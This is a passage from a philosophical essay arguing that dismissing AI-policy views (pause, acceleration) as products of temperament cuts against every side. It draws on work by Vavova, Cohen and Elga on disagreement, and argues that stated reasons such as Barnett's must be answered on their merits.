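If a preference is less credible because it came from temperament, the same objection applies to support for every plan. Worry may lead some people to support a pause, a taste for risk may lead others to support acceleration, and a trusting nature may lead others to leave safety to the labs. Someone who raises the objection only against opponents assumes that temperament shapes other people's preferences but not their own.

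Losing confidence in all the plans gives no reason to prefer any one of them, or a compromise between them. Suspending judgment wouldn't be neutral in practice, because labs would keep training new models in the meantime.

The argument could apply more strongly to one side if there were independent evidence that one temperament distorts judgment more. Vavova makes a similar point about Cohen: if Harvard's philosophers had been far more charismatic than Oxford's, he could reasonably have suspected that Harvard students were more likely to have adopted their teachers' opinions uncritically. For AI, researchers could give forecasters a personality test and check which of them predicted AI progress and accidents most accurately. We would have reason to discount anxious forecasters' p(doom) if they consistently overestimated the danger, and to raise calm forecasters' estimates if they consistently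 underestimated it.

Even that evidence wouldn't refute an argument that people can check for themselves. Barnett's case against a ten-year delay depends on how many people faster medicine would save and how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. Those numbers are right or wrong whether or not Barnett enjoys taking risks. Likewise, it makes sense to check a nervous person's warning rather than dismiss it because they are nervous.

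Temperament matters more when we have only someone's word for a claim. Elga notes that we shouldn't fully trust a well-informed but drunk weather forecaster. Similarly, if a researcher says there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and can't explain why, it's reasonable to ask how often they have been right before and whether they tend to expect the worst. Once they give their reasons, critics have to answer those reasons.
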